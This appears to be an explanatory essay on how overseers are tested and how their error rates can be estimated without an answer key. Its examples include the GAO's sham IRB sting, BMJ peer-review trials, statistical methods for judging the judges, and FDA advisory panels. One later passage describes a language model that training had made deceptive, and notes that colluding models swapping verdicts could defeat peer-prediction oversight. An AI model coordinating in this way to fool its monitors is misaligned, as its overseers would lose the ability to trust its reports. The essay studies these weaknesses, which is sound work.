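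Kutz's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) reports that, for the test, GAO's investigators invented a gel for women recovering from surgery, a company with only a mailbox for an address, and a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence. They wrote the trial plan, or protocol, with material from the internet, left parts of it vague, and mentioned animal tests that nobody had done. Katsnelson's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they modelled the gel on a real product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withdrawn because of adverse events. According to the transcript of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing on the test, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the protocol also called for putting a full litre of gel in the patient's abdomen while the surgeon was out of the room.

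GAO sent the protocol to three independent boards, which it had picked because their initial paperwork looked less burdensome than others'. Two replied with so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests, and the other wanted the diagram on which the researcher would record incisions. An employee of the first board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the second called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board."

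The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved it by seven votes to none. Coast mainly asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and its minutes described the gel as "probably very safe." The company had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. According to the subcommittee's chairman, a doctor on the board questioned this but told colleagues that the answer wouldn't affect the recommendation, and nobody checked the FDA's public database. The board's chair had relied on that recommendation without reading the full protocol, so the seven votes did not represent seven independent reviews.

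All three boards missed the forged CV and licence, even though the licence was dated 1990 and doctors in Virginia, where the researcher claimed to practise, have to renew theirs every two years. Two of the three boards did object to the missing safety evidence, so a board's catch rate depends heavily on which fault the tester plants.

GAO also invented an ethics board and registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The chairman told the hearing that the board's president was a three-legged dog called Trooper. HHS did not have to verify registrations, and it listed the board in its directory. The fake gel company then named the board as its reviewer when it applied for an "assurance", which researchers need before they can receive federal funds, and HHS approved the application. The law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate, but three employees were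 handling about 600 registrations and assurance applications a month. GAO advertised the board as "HHS approved" and promised fast reviews. Five real companies enquired, and another sent in a protocol for adding a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery. GAO turned that company away.

Coast discovered the deception in March 2009. Coast IRB's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* (2009) credited a routine audit, but the company's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, testified that he found out after the committee had asked for documents. A team then took only three or four hours to establish that the gel company didn't exist and that its licence and FDA clearance were false. Coast reported the fraud to the Justice Department, the FBI, the FDA and the state of Virginia. Dueber told the hearing that GAO had acted illegally and that Coast had spent over $100,000 defending itself. The complaint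 had some effect at first. Kutz testified that the FDA had an investigator working with a federal prosecutor to bring charges against the fake company.

The FDA then acted against Coast. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), Coast had failed to determine that the risks to volunteers were minimised and reasonable. It agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new volunteers into those under way. The FDA had no specific knowledge that any of Coast's other studies were unsafe, but customers began to leave, and on 22 April *Troubled IRB closes shop* (Katsnelson, 2009) reported that the company would close. FDA inspectors had visited Coast several times before the test and had sent it a warning in 2008 for misusing a fast-track procedure, but their inspections had not exposed the weakness in its ordinary reviews that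 one planted protocol revealed.

People in the field disagreed about how far the result extended. In Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, the head of a competing board saw "one bad apple", while the head of an accreditation body thought it naive to blame only independent boards. The test can't settle this, because one approval in three gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 91% for the approval rate, and that doesn't account for GAO's preference for boards with light paperwork. Kutz told the hearing that he couldn't say whether these were isolated cases. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that federal agencies still inspected few of the country's roughly 2,300 boards, and one agency aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year.

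Coast also argued that the gel was safe, citing a toxicology report, finished the day before the hearing, that found no scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. GAO could not rebut this, because it had not verified the other boards' fears and Kutz said he lacked the expertise to judge the risk. But GAO knew that the animal tests were fictional and that Coast had seen no evidence of safety, so approving the trial was a mistake even if the gel would have been harmless.

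### Nine major errors in a medical paper

A trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, used far more overseers and counted separate faults. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited 609 of the journal's reviewers for *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. The researchers took three published papers about randomised trials, disguised where they came from, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They asked everyone to review the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group had no training. The researchers sent out the second paper two or three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

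Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that, before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The table gives the later results.

| | Control | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in paper 2 | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Major errors found in paper 3 | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
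| Reviewers who recommended rejecting paper 2 | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more of the nine planted errors. By the third paper, the gap between trained and untrained reviewers had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for earlier scores. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on review quality, though the estimate was imprecise.

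All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial could not measure how often reviewers reject sound papers. Trained reviewers rejected more papers, which could mean that they had become better at reviewing or merely harsher. They also found more of the planted errors, which suggests some real improvement, since harshness alone would not earn a reviewer credit for finding an error.

The catch rate also depends on what counts as a catch. In the control group, reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of the reviewers recommended rejection. One serious error is enough to reject a paper. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, the chance of finding at least one would be 95% in a paper with nine errors but only 29% in a paper with one. The rejection rates should therefore give little reassurance to an editor who mostly receives papers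 with one serious flaw.

Some reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough errors. In an earlier *BMJ* study with eight planted errors, none of the 300 reviewers reported more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, was one of the reviewers. In a pair of letters she and Wells wrote to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls naming three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Testers who want to count errors should ask reviewers to list every one they find, or score the verdict if that is what they care about.

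### A yearly test for people who read smears

People in some professions take such tests routinely. In the United States, anyone who examines cervical smears for signs of cancer has to take a proficiency test every year. Congress called for the testing in a 1988 law, and national testing began in 2005. Examinees have two hours to sort ten glass slides into four categories: unsatisfactory, normal or benign, low-grade abnormality, and high-grade abnormality or cancer. Three pathologists must already have agreed on the correct category for each slide, and a biopsy must support their answer if the slide shows cancer or a precancerous change.

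Each correct answer on the ten-slide test earns ten points, and the pass mark is 90. A pathologist who calls a cancer normal earns nothing for that slide and loses another five points, so a single missed cancer means failing with at most 85. A pathologist who calls one healthy slide cancerous earns nothing for it but can still pass with 90. Anyone who fails takes another ten-slide test. After a second failure, they need extra training, and a colleague must recheck their slides until they pass a longer test. After a third, they must stop reading smears until they have done more training and passed.

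Ten slides are too few to measure one person's accuracy well. If we ignore the penalties and partial credit and assume that passing requires at least nine correct slides, a reader who is right 95% of the time will fail about 9% of tests. A reader who is right only 80% of the time will pass 38% of tests, and has a 61% chance of passing either the first attempt or the retest. The scheme is better at finding very poor readers than at separating good ones from mediocre ones, although results from several years would give a better measure of each reader.

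Smear readers know when they are taking the test. Airports can test screeners without warning by using software that inserts a threat image, a picture of a gun or bomb, into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the machine shows that the threat was artificial, and it records every catch and miss. This produces many more test cases than an annual exam, but experienced screeners may learn to recognise the pictures because they come from a library.

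### How the scores mislead

Overseers who know about a test may try harder than usual. The *BMJ* reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and some found the original articles while searching the literature. A few of those realised that someone had altered the papers and looked harder for errors, while others assumed that published work must be good. Schroter and colleagues point out that the artificial setting could also have made people less careful. An employer can reduce the problem by telling overseers that they will be tested, but not when. This is fairer than a complete surprise, and it gives them a reason to check every case.

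Planted faults may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. The test papers were worse than those the *BMJ* reviewers would normally receive. GAO's registrations with HHS included names such as "April Phuls" and a town called Chetesville, which anyone who read the forms might have noticed. Missing faults this crude is strong evidence that a check is weak, but a check that catches them may still miss subtler ones.

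The most awkward problem is that people miss more faults when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, half of them showing cancer, and missed only 12%. They knew the session was a study, so extra effort may explain part of the difference, but the difference is in the same direction as in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled.

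A test that plants many faults in a small amount of work can therefore overstate how well an overseer catches faults in normal work. The radiologists' catch rate was 88% in the special session but 70% in the clinic, and the clinic rate is the one that matters to patients. But a test with rare faults needs many cases. If at most one case in 100 contains a planted fault, a test with 60 faults needs 6,000 cases, which would take decades for an ethics board that reviews a few hundred protocols a year. Such a board has to choose between a precise test and a realistic one, and should say which it chose.

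Airport managers can use the effect. Threat images make threats seem more common than they are, which may keep screeners alert to real ones. The measured catch rate then applies only while managers keep showing the images.

### Errors the tester cannot plant

Testers can plant only errors that they can invent and recognise. GAO's investigators abandoned two of their three applications because they couldn't answer the boards' questions. They knew enough to write a protocol with flaws an outsider would recognise, such as having no evidence of safety, but not enough to plant a subtle mistake about how the gel would react with damaged tissue.

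Testers can partly avoid this problem by relying on other people's work. Biopsies establish what was on a smear, and an aviation regulator could give its reviewers old applications whose faults were discovered only after an accident. Schroter and colleagues added errors to other people's well-written papers, which takes less skill than writing a convincing bad paper. But someone still has to know that the errors matter. If a tester changes a number in a calculation they don't understand, the result may still be acceptable, or the number may clash so obviously with the next line that anyone would spot it.

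The score shows less about an overseer's overall catch rate when more of the real errors are of kinds the tester couldn't have planted. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of the real errors that are of kinds the tester could have planted. If those errors are half of the total, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 40%, if the overseer catches none of the others, to 90%, if the overseer catches them all. If they are a tenth of the total, the range is 8% to 98%. Planting more errors makes the 80% more precise but hardly narrows this range. As an AI system surpasses the experts who could design such a test, the share of errors they could have planted will probably fall, and the tester can't measure how far without counting errors the tester doesn't recognise.

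## Estimating competence without an answer key

Some statistical methods estimate how often overseers are wrong on real cases from how often they agree with each other, even if nobody knows the right verdicts. Two people who are usually right about a yes-or-no question will usually agree, because only one verdict is right, while two people who guess will agree about half the time. The methods work only if people rarely agree for some other reason, such as having learned the same mistake.

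### Three judges and no key

Suppose three radiologists judge the same 1,000 scan reports, and nobody else can tell which reports are wrong. Judge 1 is right with probability p₁, judge 2 with probability p₂ and judge 3 with probability p₃. Assume that each is equally accurate on good and bad reports, and that their errors are independent. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

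a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The algebra is easier if we define x₁ = 2p₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a judge who is never wrong. Substituting p₁ = (1 + x₁)/2, and the same for judge 2, gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = x₁x₂.

The other two pairs work the same way. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the reports, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, then x₁x₂ = 0.48, x₁x₃ = 0.32 and x₂x₃ = 0.24. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.4. The judges are therefore right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

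The equations have another solution, in which x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all negative and the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. People who are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question agree with each other just as often as people who are usually right. Ruling this solution out requires outside knowledge, normally the assumption that most judges do better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails on some kinds of cases, as it did with the students who missed more than half of the rare cancerous cells.

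Estimates made without a key are also less precise. With 1,000 reports, the 95% interval for judge 1 runs from about 85% to 95%. With a key, it would run from about 88% to 92%. Matching that precision without a key would take about seven times as many reports.

Three judges are enough even if their catch rates and false-alarm rates differ. Their verdicts on a report can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the frequencies give seven equations for seven unknowns: the share of bad reports, three catch rates and three false-alarm rates. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) states that if the judges' errors are independent and every pattern occurs at least once, the equations have exactly two solutions, one of which is the truth.

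### When the judges share a mistake

Now suppose that all three radiologists make the same mistake on a tenth of the reports, perhaps because they learned from a textbook that misdescribes one kind of bleed. On the rest they are as good as before. Judges 1 and 2 now agree on 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 = 76.6% of the reports, and the other two pairs on 69.4% and 65.8%. The same calculation gives these results:

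| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy without the shared mistakes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| True accuracy with them | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The judges got worse, but two of the three estimates went up. The effect is larger for unanimous verdicts. The estimates imply that about 99% of them are right, but only 81% are.

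The problem is not obvious from the three agreement rates, because three equations with three unknowns can fit perfectly even when the assumptions are false. Adding a fourth judge allows a check, because there are then six agreement rates for four unknowns. If errors are independent, x₁x₂ times x₃x₄, x₁x₃ times x₂x₄, and x₁x₄ times x₂x₃ must all be equal. Suppose the fourth judge is right on 60% of the ordinary reports and shares the others' mistakes. The three products are then 0.092, 0.081 and 0.077, and a large enough sample would reveal the mismatch. But if all four judges were equally accurate on the ordinary reports, the products would be equal however many mistakes the judges shared.

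*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a stricter test. A judge's accuracy on a finite set of cases is a ratio of whole numbers, so if the solution contains an irrational square root, the judges' errors on those cases weren't independent. The example with shared mistakes fails this test. But the original example would also fail if judge 1 had changed a single verdict, so the test detects dependence too slight to matter.

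*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the three-judge method to AI judges, whose errors can be strongly dependent on one another, especially when two judges are built on the same model. It explains that the size of this dependence cannot be estimated from the three judges' verdicts alone, so a limit on it has to come from another source, such as human checks. In one comparison, the method's average error without an answer key rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as dependence grew. When humans audited a random tenth of the cases, the error stayed between 0.0062 and 0.0096. The audit is a small answer key, so it works only if the humans can recognise the right verdict.

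### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a general method for any number of judges and categories. They were interested in patient records, where different observers may record different answers to the same question. The procedure is:

1. Make a first guess at the right verdict in each case, for example by majority vote.
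2. Treat the guesses as a key, and work out how often each judge gives each verdict when a particular verdict is right.
3. Use those error rates to calculate new probabilities for the right verdict in each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 gives more weight to better judges. Suppose judge 1, who is right 90% of the time, accepts a report, while judges 2 and 3, who are right 80% and 70% of the time, reject it. If the report is good, the chance of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is bad, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. If good and bad reports are equally common, this report has a 51% chance of being bad. A majority vote would also reject it, but wouldn't show how close the decision was.

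Judges can also have negative weight. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives the condition, which amounts to the judge rejecting a smaller share of bad reports than of good ones. When such a judge rejects a report, the report is more likely to be good than it was before the rejection.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which their abstract describes as "slow but sure", finds the error rates that best fit its model, so those rates can be wrong if the model is wrong. The basic model assumes that, among cases with the same right verdict, judges err independently and every case is equally difficult. Real cases vary in difficulty, and this alone makes errors correlated, even when the judges haven't copied each other or learned from the same bad textbook. If three judges are each right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both,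 their true accuracy is 75%. Any two of them agree on 70.5% of the cases, from which the three-judge formula estimates an accuracy of 82%.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, studied a data set in which the same five dentists judged thousands of dental X-rays for early decay and often disagreed. The researchers fitted several models, used each to simulate new verdicts, and compared the simulated vote counts with the real ones. Dawid and Skene's model failed this check. The models that passed let X-rays differ in difficulty and gave each dentist separate accuracies for decayed and healthy teeth.

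Anyone who uses the algorithm can run this check. Failing it is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but passing it is weaker evidence that they are right. If all five dentists overlook the same kind of decay, they will call those teeth healthy, and a model that treats the teeth as healthy can still fit their verdicts well.

### Hui and Walter's two populations

Two judges can be enough to estimate error rates without an answer key, if they judge two groups of cases with different shares of faults. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for pairs of medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. In each group, the two tests can both be positive, both be negative, or disagree in either direction. The frequencies of these four outcomes sum to one, so each group provides three independent frequencies. The two groups together provide six, which are used to estimate six unknowns: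 two miss rates, two false-alarm rates, and the share of people in each group who have the disease.

Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in two groups: 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The researchers who ran the sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, so Hui and Walter could check their estimated miss rates. Among these patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates. Because all these patients had tuberculosis, their results could not be used to check the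 estimated false-alarm rates of 0.7% for the Mantoux test and 1.6% for the Tine test.

The method requires the tests' errors to be independent. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests, although the culture results suggest that any dependence did little to distort the estimated miss rates. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists another assumption, that each test has the same error rates in every population.

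That second assumption is particularly doubtful for people, who demand more evidence before reporting a fault when faults are rare. If a hospital gave its reviewers a batch of reports from a poor AI tool and then a batch from a good one, the reviewers' error rates would probably change between the two. Mixing the batches into one queue would help if reviewers couldn't tell which tool had written each report, but not if the better tool's mistakes were also harder to spot.

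With six frequencies and six unknowns, there are no spare data to check the fit. The calculation sometimes gives an impossible answer, such as a negative error rate, which suggests that an assumption is wrong or the sample is too small. A third group is a better safeguard because it adds three frequencies but only one unknown, leaving two frequencies to test the assumptions.

### Cooke's seed questions

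The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for combining expert judgments, uses an answer key for questions other than the ones that matter. A panel might have to estimate something nobody can measure yet, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. The experts also answer about ten seed questions from their field. They don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, which asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200.

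Experts usually give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. They receive two scores:

- **Statistical accuracy** measures whether the answers fall inside and outside the ranges as often as they should. With ten questions, about one answer should fall outside. If an expert's 90% ranges were accurate, four or more would fall outside only about 1.3% of the time, so an expert with that result gets a very low score.
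- **Information** is higher when the ranges are narrower.

The analyst multiplies the scores to get each expert's weight and gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Giving all experts equal weight therefore includes many whose stated ranges are unreliable.

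*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared weighted panels with equally weighted ones in the same 33 studies. Weighted panels scored better in 32, but they were scored on the same questions used to set the weights. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the panels on the rest. Weighted panels scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if weighting made no difference. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and weighted panels scored better in 42.

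They did better because they were more informative. On questions held back from the weighting, their ranges were much narrower than those of equally weighted panels, though their average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. A regulator setting a safety margin might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

The benefit for single best estimates also looks modest. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors typically 1.65 times the weighted panel's. But combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights achieved most of the improvement, with errors only about 1.13 times the weighted panel's.

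Earlier validation studies had conflicting results. Colson and Cooke describe one by Robert Clemen, in which weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others and tested the panel on the missing one. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight. But removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the panel gives the removed tail a 32% chance instead of 50%.

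Critics have also questioned whether seed questions measure the right kind of expertise. In an exchange in *Risk Analysis*, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) objected that an evaluation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe had not used the public data on how experts performed. Bolger and Rowe replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could show whether weighting experts unequally was useful.

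The public data are enough to answer one version of the objection, that differences between experts are just luck. If they were, randomly swapping experts' answers within each panel would leave the spread of scores about the same. Cooke and colleagues did this and found that luck could not explain the real differences. So experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others. It is harder to establish whether they also do well on the questions the panel was asked to answer, because the answers to those rarely become known. It would also help if people other than the method's inventor did more of the validation.

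Analysts can check whether the weighting fails by holding back some of the seed questions. In the San Diego study, one of the 33, the weighted panel outscored the equally weighted panel on the questions used to set its weights, but scored less than half as well on the held-back ones. A good result on held-back questions shows only that experts know how uncertain they are about measurable quantities. Finding a flaw in a safety case is a different skill, and testing it with seed questions would require planted or previously discovered flaws.

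### Paying for honest answers

Raters may also give answers they don't believe, because checking takes effort or they want to please someone. An employer without an answer key can't pay them for being right. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a payment method that rewards honest answers to questions nobody can verify.

Suppose raters must say whether an AI's answer contains a serious error. Each rater answers yes or no and predicts what share of the other raters will say yes. If 30% say yes but the average prediction was 20%, yes is "surprisingly common", and raters who chose it score ln(30/20) = 0.41. Raters who said no score ln(70/80) = −0.13, because no was less common than predicted. Accurate predictions also raise a rater's score.

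The payment encourages honesty because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. A rater who notices an error has reason to think others will notice it too, so they predict a larger share of yes verdicts than someone who sees nothing wrong. The average prediction includes the lower predictions of people who saw nothing, so the rater who noticed the error expects yes to be more common than the average prediction, and expects to earn more by answering yes. In this example the minority verdict pays more, which could not happen if raters were rewarded for agreeing with the majority.

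The argument assumes that raters start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and update them rationally. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the scheme by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. Claiming to recognise invented items lowered people's scores heavily, and people whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of them. The researchers could see that the scheme worked because they had planted the false items. Lehmann (2024) reviewed such schemes and found that most are too complicated to explain easily to participants, which makes them difficult to test. Raters who don't understand how they are paid may not respond as the theory predicts.

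Peer prediction, a related family of methods, can do without the raters' forecasts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it on language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The second model's score is

log P(first answer, given the second answer) − log P(first answer).

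If seeing the second answer raises the expert's probability for the first from 40% to 60%, the second model's score is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will say. The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is true, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and retrained it using these scores. The model regained most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Weak models asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

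They prove that if all the models and experts start from the same beliefs, none can expect to gain by being dishonest while the others are honest, and that a large and varied enough group can approximately make up for differences in those beliefs. But the proof doesn't rule out coordination among the models. If every model swapped "safe" and "unsafe" and the expert knew about the swap, each answer would predict the others just as well as before. The three-judge equations have the same ambiguity, because judges who are usually wrong agree as often as judges who are usually right.

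Honest models can also share a false belief, especially if they are copies of one another or learned from the same data. Their answers will then predict each other well, so the mistake will score well. Qiu and colleagues knew that their retrained model had become more truthful because they tested it on questions with known answers.

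## Advisory panels and safety boards

An oversight body that cannot judge a piece of work can appoint specialists who can. Drug regulators consult panels of doctors and statisticians, and companies put specialists on their boards. But the body then has to judge the specialists. When two of them disagree, it has to decide which one to believe without fully understanding the dispute.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-experts problem. Goldman's novice knows too little to check the experts' answers against an opinion of their own, and can't become an expert in time. The worry is old. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might still have:

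1. the arguments each expert gives, including their replies to each other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their ability, including the credentials they have awarded
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

### Trying the evidence on Aduhelm

The FDA's review of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, is a good case for trying these checks because the experts disagreed sharply. The manufacturer, Biogen, had run two large trials with the same design and stopped both when early data suggested they would fail. Fuller data then showed that the high dose helped in one trial but not in the other. Senior FDA reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but an FDA statistician did not. In November 2020 the agency asked an advisory committee of 11 outside experts whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten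 voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later.

Much of the dispute consisted of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check. But a novice can sometimes see that one expert keeps answering objections while the other does not. The drug's supporters blamed the failed trial partly on patients who had declined unusually fast. Scott Emerson, a statistician on the committee, compared such explanations to shooting at a barn and then painting a target around the bullet holes. A novice can understand why an explanation found after the fact is weak, so this evidence favours the committee. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is a much poorer sign of expertise, since people can practise it.

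**Numbers.** Ten votes against none looks decisive, but Goldman shows that it depends on how the experts reached their opinions. Suppose expert X says that a claim H is true, and expert Y agrees. The odds on H should then be multiplied by

[P(X says H, if H is true) / P(X says H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)].

Suppose a novice is 50% confident in a claim, H, and expert X, who is right 80% of the time, endorses it. X is four times as likely to endorse H if it is true as if it is false, so the novice's confidence should rise to 80%. If a second expert, Y, is equally accurate and endorses H independently, confidence should rise to 94%. But if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds nothing, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. A small group of experts who think for themselves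 can therefore deserve more weight than a large group who follow a leader.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument is not always true. It could fail, for example, if followers are good at choosing leaders, because their number would then be some evidence of the leader's reliability. The correction is reasonable, but it helps only a novice who knows how the followers chose.

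The Aduhelm committee's members had read the same briefing material and listened to one another for hours, so their ten votes against the drug were weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would have been. However, the FDA had prepared the briefing jointly with Biogen, and much of it favoured the drug, so the members' opposition is unlikely to have come from it.

**Credentials.** These don't help here, since the FDA's reviewers and the committee's members were all well qualified.

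**Interests.** Biogen stood to earn billions of dollars. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The FDA's reviewers had no such stake, although a congressional investigation later criticised how closely they had worked with Biogen.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone outside on the day can see whether the prediction was right. A novice can identify an expert by watching many such predictions come true. The FDA required another trial to confirm Aduhelm's benefit. Biogen gave up both the drug and the trial in 2024, saying it was changing its priorities, so the trial never settled who had been right.

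A novice would have had good reason to side with the committee, mainly because of the arguments and because its members had gone against their own briefing, but the most useful kind of evidence never became available.

### What 298 votes show

FDA panels vote on many products, so researchers can at least count how often the agency follows their votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%.

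| Question before the panel | FDA approved after a vote in favour | FDA did not approve after a vote against |
|---|---|---|
| First approval of a drug | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| New use for an approved drug | 33 of 36 (92%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

The other 34 votes concerned withdrawals and safety measures, and the FDA's action matched 29 of them.

Part of the agreement comes from both sides saying yes so often. Of the 207 votes on first approvals, 147 were positive, and the FDA approved 162 of the drugs. If the two had decided independently at those rates, they would have agreed about 62% of the time. A panel that voted yes to everything would have matched the FDA 78% of the time. They actually agreed on 88% of first approvals, so the agency and its panels did share a view of which drugs were good, but less strongly than the 88% suggests.

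The panel and the agency could also share a mistaken view, because they study the same trials and the panel reads the agency's summary of them. The FDA then knows the panel's vote when it decides. Suppose it follows its panels 88% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The match rate will be 88% whether panels are right in 95% of cases or in 55%. The FDA would then be like Goldman's Y, who agrees with X whether or not X is right, and whose agreement therefore adds nothing to X's opinion.

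Disagreement doesn't show who was right either. Of the 36 mismatches, 20 were first approvals after a negative vote, which might suggest that the agency is more lenient than its advisers. But *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA departed from its panels in 22% of cases and was stricter than they were in three quarters of those. That study included medical devices and covered different years, which may explain the difference. It also found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a divided panel, which seems sensible because a vote of six to five is weak evidence for either side.

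To find out who was right, researchers would need to follow the products afterwards, for example by counting how many approved drugs later failed a confirmatory trial or left the market for safety reasons. Nobody can do the same for a drug that never reached patients, so the count would reveal much more about wrongful approvals than about wrongful rejections.

### Fewer panels at the FDA

The FDA held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of approved drugs that the agency had referred to a panel also fell, from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

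The FDA held seven advisory panel meetings in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that the agency went against three of the seven panels, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024 (McKenzie, 2026, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, since the 95% confidence interval for the 43% figure runs from about 10% to 82%.

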